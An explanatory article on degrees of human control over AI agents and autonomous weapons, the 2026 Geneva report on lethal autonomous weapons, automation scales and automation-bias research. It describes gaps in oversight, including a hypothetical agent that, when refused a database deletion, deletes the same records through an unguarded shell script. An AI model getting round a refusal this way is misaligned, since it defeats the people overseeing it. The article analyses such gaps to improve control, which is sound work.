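# Degrees of human control over AI agents and how far each can be verified

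## Human control, its four degrees and what it means to verify them

Human control over an AI system is people's power to decide what it does. This can mean being able to switch the system off, choose its task, block a particular action, or decide what the finished product contains. Diplomats negotiating over autonomous weapons ask for "meaningful human control", which requires the human part in a decision to be more than nominal. Aviation engineers, lawmakers and AI companies define control in their own ways, and a system that meets one definition can fail another.

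Even a single government can hold two views of human control. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) compares American policy on weapons and driverless cars. A 2012 Department of Defense directive required that autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", while later Department of Transportation guidelines no longer assumed a human driver. Firlej and Taeihagh sort the rules they found into direct control, such as an operator's ability to override a machine's decision, and indirect control, which is the trust people can place in a system's performance because of how engineers designed and tested it.

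Direct control of AI agents falls mostly to the user. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that guidelines and interface messages tell users to audit, review and double-check, but that users have almost none of the mechanisms they would need to do this well.

### Agents, tool calls and harnesses

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or a database. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes these steps as a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts through a tool, observes the result and repeats. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent by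 this definition.

The model cannot touch a database directly. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The model outputs a tool call, which is a structured request to run a tool. Other software, which engineers call the harness, runs the tool calls and can also allow, block or pause them.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a tool call through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The shell tool, for instance, takes a command, a folder to run it in and a time limit. The model then outputs either a final message for the user or a tool call. In Bolin's example, the tool call names the shell tool, gives a command that prints the file README.md, and includes an identifying label. The command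 doesn't run until the harness runs it. The harness then adds the printed text to the conversation under the same label and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model outputs a final message, and a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

A person can allow or refuse a single action only between the request and its execution, and whoever runs the tool controls that interval. This is usually the company that deploys the agent. But Anthropic runs web searches and some code on its own servers, and in most cases that work is complete by the time the customer's software receives the response.

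### Four degrees of control over one database

Suppose a retailer has a live database of customers with many duplicates in it, and the sales director tells an agent to remove them. The agent has a tool for running database commands. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of an open standard for connecting models to outside software, includes a sample of just such a tool, named execute_sql. Its arguments are a region and the text of a command in SQL, the standard language for databases. After a few queries to look around, the agent's model outputs a tool call with this command:

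`DELETE FROM customers WHERE id NOT IN (SELECT MIN(id) FROM customers GROUP BY email)`

In plain words: group the customers by email address, keep the record with the lowest number in each group, and delete the rest.

Activation control is the power to start and stop the agent. The director has it if they can launch the run and press a key to end it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the Esc key cancels the tool call in progress, according to *How Claude Code works*. Stopping the agent does not undo what it has already done. Claude Code can restore files it has edited, but it cannot reverse its actions on remote systems, including databases, so pressing Esc after a database deletion has gone through does not recover the data.

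Goal-setting control is the power to set the agent's task and to limit what it may touch, for how long and on whose instructions. The director uses this power to define what counts as a duplicate and to put the table of past orders off limits. The director can write that limit into the instructions, but it is safer for a database administrator to give the agent an account that cannot open the table. Anthropic cautions that early instructions can get lost when Claude Code compresses a long conversation into a summary. Technical limits have gaps too. Codex's sandbox restricts the files and networks that a command can reach, but Bolin notes that it applies only to Codex's own shell tool and not to tools from other suppliers.

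Step approval is the power to allow or refuse individual actions before they take effect. Here the harness would show the DELETE command in a permission prompt, a message that asks the user to approve a tool call, and wait for the answer. Under the Model Context Protocol, a human "should" always be able to deny a tool call. The protocol uses "must" for requirements, so this is a recommendation, and a product can comply without giving anyone step approval. The protocol also leaves the design of the interaction to the product's developers.

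Output determination is the power to decide what the result contains, beyond accepting or rejecting it. The director would have it by going through the suspected duplicates pair by pair, choosing which record to keep and which of two phone numbers to put in it. Only approving the cleaned database would not be enough.

The four degrees are not cumulative, so a person can have a higher degree of control without the lower ones. Suppose the director sets the goal and then hands the run to an operator, who approves every command. The operator has complete step approval but no say over the goal. If the director's definition of a duplicate is a bad one, the operator can refuse commands until the job fails but cannot change the definition. The director has goal-setting control but never sees a step. Output determination can also be separate from control over starting and stopping the agent. A clerk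 might compile by hand the exact list of records to delete, while only the IT department can start or stop the agent.

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, distinguish these people for the same reason. Their "delegator" sets the objective and grants the authority, and an operator may handle approval or takeover on the delegator's behalf. The retailer's customers are neither, although it is their records that may be lost. Zhu and Cai argue that a single ladder of autonomy hides the variables that matter most for usefulness and risk. They also point out that a series of individually permitted tool calls can produce a result that nobody would have permitted. An operator who sees one command at a time would struggle to notice this.

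### In, on and out of the loop

Most public discussion of human control uses an older vocabulary. The "loop" is the repeating decision cycle of an automated system. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds the idea in a 1965 review for NASA, which divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. A middle category, "on the loop", joined the other two as automation spread. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), which examines a public collection of the loops that developers write for coding agents, gives the three labels these meanings:

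- In the loop, a person approves every consequential action before it runs.
- On the loop, the agent proceeds without asking, while a person watches a dashboard or waits for alerts and steps in when something unusual comes up.
- Out of the loop, the agent works by itself and a person gives it direction only now and then.

In that collection, 36 percent of the loops include human approval, mostly for actions that are destructive, financial or external, or that affect systems in live use. The retailer's DELETE command would count as both destructive and affecting a live system.

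DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Department of Defense to stop using these labels. One problem is that the label depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop is driving as a whole, but on the loop if it is only regulating speed and distance. Similarly, the retailer's director, who ordered the cleanup and will inspect it afterwards, is arguably in the loop if the loop is the entire cleanup, but out of it if the loop is one SQL command.

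DiNapoli's more relevant complaint here is that the labels set no threshold for involvement, so a human counts as in the loop whether or not they are paying attention. An operator who clicks "approve" on a SQL query is in the loop even if they cannot read SQL. American delegates to international talks on autonomous weapons, quoted by Firlej and Taeihagh, similarly observed that an operator who presses a button by reflex to approve recommended strikes exercises "little, if any, judgment" over the use of force. The labels can help an investigator work out where in the process to look for a person, but what that person can achieve depends on other things, such as what they know, how much time they have and which responses are available.

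### What control requires

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more exactly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The definition draws on control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to keep a system on target. Achieving a goal takes a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. A thermostat, for example, reads the temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the heater on or off. Its next reading shows the heater's effect.

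The part that makes the decision also needs a model of the thing it regulates, so that it can predict what each intervention will cause. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby proposed this in 1970 as the good regulator theorem. The operator at the permission prompt senses by seeing the command and, ideally, the number of records it would delete. The model is the operator's understanding of what that command does to this particular data, and the intervention is pressing the "refuse" button. The loop is incomplete if the operator has the button but does not understand the command, or if an expert reads the command in a log the next morning, when it is too late to refuse it.

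A complete loop can still be too weak for its task. Under Ashby's law of requisite variety (1956), a system needs enough different responses to counteract the different disturbances it will meet. Chin and colleagues give the examples of a heater too small for a blizzard and a thermostat that takes one reading a year.

A permission prompt gives the operator too few responses, and the shortage can be counted. Suppose the agent's command deletes ten customer records, each of which may or may not be a true duplicate. There are then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible situations. Approving gives the right result only if all ten records are duplicates, and refusing only if none are. In the other 1,022 situations, the operator must either lose a real customer or keep a duplicate, however carefully they read the prompt. A wider choice of responses can fix this. If the operator could strike individual records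 from the list, they could produce the right result in every situation, but they would then be doing something much closer to output determination than to step approval.

Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do, and only the response it will actually make counts toward control. A heater powerful enough to warm a room may still fail to do so because someone configured it never to run at full strength.

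Chin and colleagues mean their account to cover governments and companies as well as machines, and they deliberately leave "plausible" and "reliable" to be defined for each context. They also say little about the overseer's state of mind. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) is more specific about this, holding that a person's oversight is effective if and only if the person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power corresponds roughly to intervention, and epistemic access to sensing. Self-control and fitting intentions concern the overseer as a person. For example, an operator who has the necessary information and the means to intervene but does not care to use them lacks fitting intentions.

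### Presence, exercise and effect

Verifying a human control means establishing its presence, exercise and effect. Presence means that the mechanism exists. Exercise means that a person used it in a given run. Effect means that using it changes outcomes when it should. For the retailer's database, the three are as follows.

| Degree of control | Presence | Exercise | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation control | The harness has a working stop key | Someone started the run, or stopped it | Deletions cease before more records go |
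| Goal-setting control | Someone can set the task and restrict the agent's account | The director wrote the task and had the account restricted | The agent stays within the customer table even when its plan leads elsewhere |
| Step approval | The harness pauses before each deletion | A person answered the prompt | A wrong deletion meets a refusal and does not happen by another route |
| Output determination | Someone can edit the list of records | The director chose which records survive | The final database matches those choices |

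Each column requires different evidence. An inspector can often establish presence from the code and settings. Verifying exercise requires records of the run, which may exist. Claude Code, for example, saves each message, tool use and result to a file on the user's computer. Verifying effect requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the person, which an ordinary record does not show.

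A control can be present and in use and still have no effect. Suppose the DELETE command reaches the operator after sixty harmless prompts. It looks like a textbook way of removing duplicates, so the operator approves it. But 4,000 of the retailer's customers signed up in a shop and never gave an email address. SQL puts all records with no email value into one group, and the command keeps one record per group, so it deletes the records of 3,999 real customers. The prompt worked and the log shows that a named person approved the command, but the same records would have been deleted if nobody had been asked.

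Several things could explain the operator's click. One is "approval fatigue", which Mitchell and colleagues describe as users ceasing to pay close attention to what they approve after repeated prompts. Another is automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Or the operator may have been alert but unable to see how many records the command would remove.

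A refusal can be just as ineffective. If the harness asks for approval of database commands but not of shell commands, the agent's next tool call may delete the same records through a script. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes the overseer's capability, which includes authority, skill, willingness and awareness of the situation, from the feasibility of the intervention, which depends on whether an available action addresses the risk at that moment. Training the operator would improve capability but would not stop the agent from running the script.

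Approvals alone don't indicate failure, because most commands are harmless and a careful operator approves them. The log of sixty-one approvals would look the same up to the last entry whether the operator had studied every command or none. One way to tell these operators apart is a seeded test, in which someone slips a known bad item into a reviewer's normal work to see whether the reviewer catches it. The retailer could run one safely by pointing a faulty DELETE command at a copy of the database and seeing whether the operator refuses it.

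## The autonomous weapons text adopted in Geneva in 2026

Diplomats have argued for more than a decade about the difference between an operator of an autonomous weapon who decides and one who merely clicks. Their main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts working under this treaty in Geneva adopted a report on how humans should control autonomous weapons. The group decides by consensus, so the United States, Russia or any other party could have blocked the report.

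The report calls for "control and human judgment". Campaigners had started with a more demanding phrase.

### The meaning of "meaningful"

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" to the debate in 2013. The British government had said that humans would always control its weapons, and the group asked what this would involve. Article 36 wanted international law to require meaningful human control over every individual attack, not only over the decision to send a weapon into battle.

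Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 gave the phrase more content in a 2016 briefing paper for the Geneva talks. They began with two cases that most people would reject. One is a machine that uses force with no human control at all. The other is a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation. Their elements of meaningful human control are:

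- predictable, reliable and transparent technology
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use
- timely human judgment and action, and a potential for timely intervention
- accountability to a certain standard

Only the third element concerns what a person does while the weapon is operating, and Roff and Moyes want that person to be able to intervene, not to intervene constantly. Engineers work on the first element years before an attack, and accountability comes after the attack.

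Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigned against autonomous weapons, concentrated on the moment of attack. In a 2016 essay Sharkey adapted an older engineering scale of automation into five levels of human supervision:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program suggests several targets and a person chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects the target and a person must approve it before the attack.
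4. A program selects the target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. A program selects the target and starts the attack with no human involvement.

Level 1 comes close to output determination, because a person decides what the attack will hit. Level 3 is step approval. Level 4 reverses the default, so an operator who is distracted or slow in effect approves the attack. At level 5, people can still launch the weapon, limit its task beforehand and perhaps recall it, but they have no say over individual targets.

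Sharkey accepted level 1, and level 2 if the person actually deliberates over the suggestions, but rejected level 3 because of automation bias. A later case supports this objection. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy West Point, describes Israel's use of Lavender, a system that generated tens of thousands of potential human targets in Gaza. Operators often spent about twenty seconds on a target before authorizing a strike, and the system had a reported error rate of 10 percent. If an operator approved every target, about one in ten would have been wrong, and each would have had a human authorization on record.

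Some people who supported the aim of "meaningful human control" criticised the phrase. In *Taming Killer Robots*, a US Air Force paper, Cook recommended it as an additional legal standard but called it "useless, and potentially harmful, without further refinement". Philosophers later developed a theory of meaningful human control, while diplomats turned to other terms. UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, published a programme for the September 2026 session that listed a side event with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

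### The American standard

The United States never adopted the phrase. It keeps the wording of the Department of Defense's 2012 Directive 3000.09, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to the Congressional Research Service, the department last updated the directive in January 2023. The Lieber Institute's May 2026 account mentions no later update, and Sari (2026), a legal study of how such weapons select targets, still cites the version of 25 January 2023.

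The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator". It permits such weapons, subject to testing and legal review. They must also complete their engagements within a period and an area that fit the commander's intentions, or else break off or request further input from the operator. This is mostly goal-setting control, because a person decides where and for how long the weapon may fight, and engineers have to build it to stay within those limits.

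What counts as "appropriate" depends on the system, the mission and even the function within a single weapon. For example, the Lieber Institute says a defensive counter-drone system under heavy threat may need less real-time human input than a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target, then crashes into it) over a city. The United States defends this flexibility by arguing that a fixed threshold would suit some weapons and cripple others. American delegates add that the laws of war already demand human judgment where it matters, that adversaries would not accept the same constraints, and that commanders remain accountable in any case.

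The flexibility makes the standard hard to check from outside. An inspector would first have to know what level the Pentagon considers appropriate for a given weapon on a given mission. If the directive instead required approval of every target, an inspector could look for the approval mechanism. The Lieber Institute analysis sees real advantages in the American approach but warns that without stronger safeguards it could become "more formal than substantive".

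### Which weapons the report covers

Paragraph 25 of the Geneva report characterizes a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons ..." that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes this wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) and considers it a mixed success.

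The whole paragraph depends on what a system is capable of doing. Hours before the adoption, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said on the record that the words "is capable of" govern the whole sentence. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he explained that neither a system's purpose nor its primary function matters. The group had considered proposals based on purpose or primary function but had not adopted them.

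Under the experts' definition, a weapon that can choose and attack targets by itself remains an autonomous weapon even if its operators have switched on step approval, a mode in which they approve each target. So the experts could have required this mode for every weapon in the category without contradicting their definition.

The chair distinguished a class of targets, within which the system works out what to attack, from a specific group that personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. Giving a weapon a class of targets does not exclude it from the category in paragraph 25, but the contrast implies that sending it against a particular formation may. In the terms used for AI agents, a commander who specifies a class of targets sets a goal, while one who chooses the formation has gone some way towards determining the output.

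Sari's main concern is the phrase "operating together". Earlier drafts used "functionally integrated", which limited the system to components the weapon needs in order to work. This would exclude a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The chair said the new phrase has the same meaning. Sari doubts this, because in a networked force one sensor may find a target, another system may confirm it and a third may attack it, and the next attack may use a different set. It may then be impossible to say in advance which combination is the weapon.

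### Five measures in the December draft

The group had negotiated for three years over a draft that the chair revised repeatedly. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of 18 December 2025, states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" so that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law, in particular international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. That law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid causing civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage, and take precautions. The draft then lists measures by which states "should" ensure this judgement and control.

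| Measure in the December 2025 draft | When a person acts | Degree of control |
|---|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, including a human assessment of the legal obligations | Mainly before launch | Goal-setting control |
| Effects that the users can anticipate and control, through limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Before launch | Goal-setting control |
| No significant change to mission parameters by the system without human intervention | Before launch, and again if the mission has to change | Goal-setting control, with approval of changes to the mission |
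| Timely deactivation, or a mechanism by which the weapon destroys, deactivates or neutralizes itself | During the mission, or only before launch if the mechanism is automatic | Activation control |
| A defined perimeter and use against military objects only | Before launch | Goal-setting control |

Four of the five measures are mainly forms of goal-setting control. The draft relies chiefly on limits that people set in advance, with deactivation as the fallback.

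The backstop is weaker than it looks because the draft joins deactivation and self-destruction with "and/or". A state could comply by fitting a timer that disables the weapon after an hour, even if nobody could stop it before then. The timer limits the harm a malfunction can do, but it is another limit set in advance. The person who launched the weapon has given up the ability to stop it, which is half of activation control.

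None of the measures requires a person to approve each engagement. The rule on mission parameters comes closest. If a weapon's instructions are to attack radar stations in a valley, it may not also attack trucks, or radar stations in the next valley, unless a human intervenes. But it may attack every radar station it finds in the valley without further approval, up to the number the commander allowed. Output determination is also absent, since no measure requires a commander to choose the individual objects the weapon will strike.

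Applied to the retailer's database, these rules would give the agent a restricted account, a time limit and a stop key, but the agent could still run the faulty DELETE command without showing it to anyone.

### What changed in September

The measures are in paragraph 36 of the adopted report. The South Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21 reported that the final text omits several safeguards from the drafts. Its article *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), by Oh Se-jin, compares the final text with the chair's draft of June 2026.

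The adopted text no longer includes a limit on the number of engagements. The limit was already missing from the suggestions the chair circulated at the start of the final week. Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the International Committee of the Red Cross asked for it to be restored, and the ICRC called it concrete guidance on the scale of an operation, not mere duplication. A limit on area and time restricts the number of attacks only indirectly. A weapon confined to one square kilometre for one hour might strike once or thirty times, depending on what it finds there and how many munitions it carries.

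Sources conflict on whether the rule on mission parameters was deleted. The magazine 한겨레21 lists it among the deletions. But on the afternoon of 4 September, Turkey recorded its understanding that paragraph 36(d) does not preclude autonomous functions within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", including for self-protection and navigation. That remark makes little sense unless 36(d) still dealt with mission parameters at the time. The negotiators may have removed the rule when they met again that evening to finish the report, or the magazine may have treated a reworded rule as a deleted one. Without the rule, a weapon could meet every other limit at launch and widen its own task later.

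The chair's suggestions also changed the standard at the head of the measures from "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment", and moved context into a separate paragraph about the factors a person should consider. Presenting the adopted report at a preparatory meeting a week later, the chair again spoke of control and human judgment, without "context-appropriate". In the transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair also says that the report specifies how people exercise this control.

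The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, records states disagreeing about how binding the measures are. Bangladesh complained that expressions such as "can limit" and "taking into account" risked "turning essential safeguards into options". Canada read the measures as options from which states choose according to their circumstances. The Red Cross said that every measure applies to every autonomous weapon, although the details vary, and that the wording was already mild. The measures set no maximum area or duration, and two of them required only that a user *can* do the things listed.

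Turkey's statement is weak evidence of how this ended. Turkey named six paragraphs that contain the word "must", and paragraph 36 was not among them, but Turkey did not present the list as complete.

### Control with or without "human"

The change of word order was one of the most contested points of the final week. The distinction between judgment and control, which Pakistan explained in September 2025 according to 한겨레21, helps explain why. In Pakistan's account, human judgment means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and whether the attacker has taken every feasible precaution. Human control is the ability to act on those decisions by starting an attack, stopping one in progress, or changing its method or target.

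A person can have judgment without control. A commander might assess a strike carefully, launch a weapon that nobody can recall, and then watch a school bus enter the area. The commander may now judge that the attack should stop, but cannot stop it.

The United States wanted the report to require only judgment. In March 2026 its delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. A commander who launches a weapon that can't be recalled could meet this standard by acting carefully and in good faith at launch. The standard would also be difficult to verify, because good faith is a state of mind. More than 70 states at the same session supported a binding standard of meaningful or context-appropriate human control.

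The compromise wording was "control and human judgment". Portugal objected that the new word order might allow a machine to supply the control, which it said must also be human. Britain held that human mechanisms were only one part of the controls that keep a weapon lawful, alongside engineering and governance, and that it was essential for humans to make the legal judgments. Greece preferred the old word order but accepted the new one because the surrounding text made clear that humans exercise the control. Human Rights Watch (2026), which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, asked the group to put "human" before both nouns.

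Israel explained that opponents of the old phrase, "human judgment and control", feared that presenting it as a single concept could suggest that someone must supervise the weapon continuously. Israel argued that people can exercise judgment through the design of the system, its operating limits, the mission plan and the decision to activate it. Turkey likewise stated before the adoption that the references to control and judgment should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" over a weapon in every phase of its use.

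Singapore made this argument most concretely. One proposal would have required people to keep the capacity to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore's delegate described an air defence system facing threats that arrive within seconds, too quickly for a human to intervene meaningfully. This is a strong argument against requiring human approval of each interception, but a weaker one against requiring approval for autonomous weapons in general, because a drone that circles over a town for an hour leaves much more time to request and receive approval. The report could have treated the two cases differently.

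Even the Red Cross did not ask for approval of each engagement. It agreed with Switzerland, Ireland and France that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. In its view, the law requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. This is a strict requirement, because a commander who releases a drone over an area for a week cannot anticipate who will walk through that area on the sixth day, even if the drone stays within its perimeter.

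### The prohibitions that negotiators removed

In a working paper for the August session, the Red Cross backed a clause prohibiting the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires (ICRC, 2026). It paired this with a clause requiring the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch also urged the group to keep these four requirements.

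Negotiators removed both clauses in the last days of the talks. 한겨레21 reports that Israel wanted the prohibition to mention only limiting effects, not anticipating them. Israel argued that the law requires a reasonable estimate of expected harm, based on the information available before an attack, and that surprises are common on a battlefield. The United States called the clause redundant because another paragraph already confined these weapons to lawful uses. Austria answered that the clause had long been in the draft without objection and fully reflected existing law.

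Russia, India and Israel questioned the meaning of the terms used for the four properties, such as "explainability" and "traceability". A representative of the University of Nottingham offered definitions from AI and robotics. Traceability, for instance, meant recording and preserving a weapon's inputs, outputs and actions so that people could reconstruct them. Turkey said that absolute predictability was an unrealistic standard for systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that nobody had asked for absolute predictability. The final report uses none of the four terms. According to the chair, they were replaced by a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of the weapons in different circumstances.

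The chair also removed a paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. According to a United Nations transcript from 3 September, the chair did so because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" would have weakened obligations that states already have. Cuba, New Zealand and Chile were among those that regretted the removal. In another transcript from the same day, Norway called the remaining compromise a "razor-thin landing zone" and warned that it might not survive further weakening.

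The deletions removed from the report the words closest to the first element on Roff and Moyes's list, which was predictable, reliable and transparent technology. Their demand for accountability fared better. The chair's summary includes measures on responsibility, and the December draft had already stated that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.

### The Review Conference

The report is a set of "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", and does not bind any state. It went to the treaty's Review Conference in November 2026 with a recommendation that states endorse the elements and decide how to continue.

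Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), judged that the final text failed to reflect all the progress made but gave states a sufficient basis to begin negotiating a law. Austria agreed and argued that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would resolve nothing. Russia saw no case for new restrictions and wanted to leave the "specific forms and methods" of human control to individual states.

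The conference ended closer to the Russian position. On 21 November, CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that states had agreed to keep talking but made no firm commitment to restrain the weapons. Opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, had weakened the agreement, which left open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

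### What an outsider could check

If a state says its new drone complies with the measures, how much of that claim another government, the Red Cross or a court could verify depends on whether they have the weapon, its records, or only the results of its attacks.

An outsider with a sample of the weapon could check that several mechanisms are present. Engineers could send the deactivation signal, or let the timer run out, and see whether the drone shuts down. They could set a perimeter and see whether the drone turns back at the edge, and place decoys on a test range to see whether a limit on target types holds. 한겨레21 describes how a system trained to recognize soldiers with rifles might instead learn to look for people holding something long and thin, and so attack a civilian with an umbrella or a crutch. Engineers could test for this error by including umbrellas among the decoys, much as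 the retailer might use seeded tests on its operator.

Inspectors would learn less from these trials about how a weapon would behave in the field. Jamming could block the deactivation signal, and a software update could change how the drone recognizes targets without altering anything visible. Sari's point about networks also applies, because in combat the drone may select targets with the help of sensors and software that the inspectors never saw.

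To find out whether anyone used the controls on a particular mission, an investigator would need the area, duration and target types that the commander entered, the log of what the weapon did, and the legal assessment that preceded the launch. The army that carried out the attack holds all of these records. The traceability clause would at least have encouraged states to create and keep such logs. Moon A-young of the peace group PEACEMOMO, who followed the sessions in Geneva, told 한겨레21 that removing it weakens the basis for working out what went wrong after an accident. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that nothing in the report requires states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data.

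An outsider without access to the weapon or its records can still observe where and when strikes occur. That would be enough to detect breaches of some limits if states announced them in advance. For example, satellite images would show a strike ten kilometres outside a declared perimeter. A limit on the number of engagements would have been the easiest to monitor, because it only requires counting strikes. But commanders have good reason to keep their limits secret, and an observer who does not know them cannot tell whether a strike was ordered or resulted from a malfunction.

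The human assessment of legal obligations is the hardest measure to verify. A signed form shows that an officer was responsible for the decision, but not how long the officer spent on it or whether the officer would ever have refused. Under the December draft, states were to reduce automation bias "as much as possible", but the draft included no way of measuring it. An army could measure it in training by mixing unlawful targets with lawful ones and counting how many of the unlawful ones its officers approve. It could give the results to an outsider without revealing any source code.

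## The ten-level scale of automation

Sharkey's five levels for weapons derive from a scale for underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control remote vehicles that search the seabed and recover objects. An operator who steers every movement works slowly and makes mistakes, but Sheridan and Verplank thought a fully autonomous machine unlikely. Their table lists the possibilities from full human control to full autonomy.

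| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The human does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the human need not follow |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the human may or may not take |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves |
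| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the human in plenty of time to stop it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always tells the human what it did |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the human what it did only if asked |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and tells the human what it did only if it decides that the human should know |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job, and whether to tell the human about it |

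Levels 7 to 9 differ only in reporting, since the human cannot prevent the action at any of them. Moving from level 9 to level 7 would therefore not help an operator protect the retailer's customer records, though it would greatly help a later investigation.

### Approval and veto

The permission prompt for the DELETE command is level 5, because the command runs only if the operator approves it. At level 6, as at Sharkey's level 4, silence counts as consent, so the harness would announce the command and run it after, say, one minute unless the operator objected.

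Suppose the operator has other work and looks at the screen once every five minutes, while the agent proposes sixty commands at random moments. With a one-minute veto, the operator sees about one command in five before it runs, so about 48 of the sixty run unread. With approval, the operator sees all sixty, but the agent waits two and a half minutes for each on average, or two and a half hours altogether. That delay is why businesses are tempted by level 6, which may be the better choice for actions that are easy to undo.

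The length of the veto period therefore matters as much as the level. The 1978 table gives the human "plenty of time" to veto, but the shorter version most engineers now use allows only a restricted time. An overnight veto period for a database deletion could give an operator more real control than a prompt they must answer while a customer is on the phone.

Level 6 also leaves less evidence. At level 5, the log at least contains a click by a named person. At level 6, the log is the same whether the operator read the command and agreed with it or was absent. The company could require the operator to confirm having read each command, but if the system waits for that confirmation before executing the command, it is effectively back at level 5.

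### Four functions instead of one number

The ten levels mostly describe who decides on an action. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function can be anywhere from manual to fully automatic. In a hospital, for example, a computer might diagnose a patient without help and leave the treatment entirely to the doctor, or the doctor might make the diagnosis and a computer then choose the drug.

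They wanted designers to choose the amount of automation function by function, because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. The retailer could set up its cleanup in two ways that are both level 5 on the original scale:

| Function | Agent-led cleanup | Operator-led cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The agent chooses and runs the queries | The operator chooses and runs the queries |
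| Analysing it | The agent works out which records are duplicates | Software counts the records for each email address, and the operator interprets the counts |
| Choosing an action | The agent proposes one command, which needs approval | The agent proposes one command, which needs approval |
| Carrying it out | The harness sends the command to the database | The harness sends the command to the database |

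In the operator-led cleanup, the operator sees a group of 4,000 records with no email address before the agent proposes anything, so the DELETE command would look alarming. In the agent-led cleanup, the operator first sees the problem as a line of SQL that looks correct. The two operators have very different chances of catching the mistake, even though the prompt, the buttons and the level of automation are the same.

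Even the four functions leave out the director, who decided what counts as a duplicate before the agent gathered any information. A profile based on them can show the operator's role in a run, but not who sets the goals.

### Missed events and false alarms

Psychologists have measured how well people catch mistakes when a computer does part of the work. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students that Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. When a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, they had to press the right button. For half of them, an automated aid announced these events and recommended a response.

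Each student faced 100 events. The aid was right about 88 of them, gave no instruction for six, and gave a wrong one for the other six. The researchers told the students in advance that the aid could fail but that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate.

According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events that it failed to announce, compared with 3 percent for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, although the instruments in front of them contradicted it. Nearly a quarter followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

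On average, these students thought the aid announced about 81 percent of events, when it announced 94 percent. They would have learned nothing new from a warning that the computer can make mistakes, which is a bad sign for AI products that rely on such warnings.

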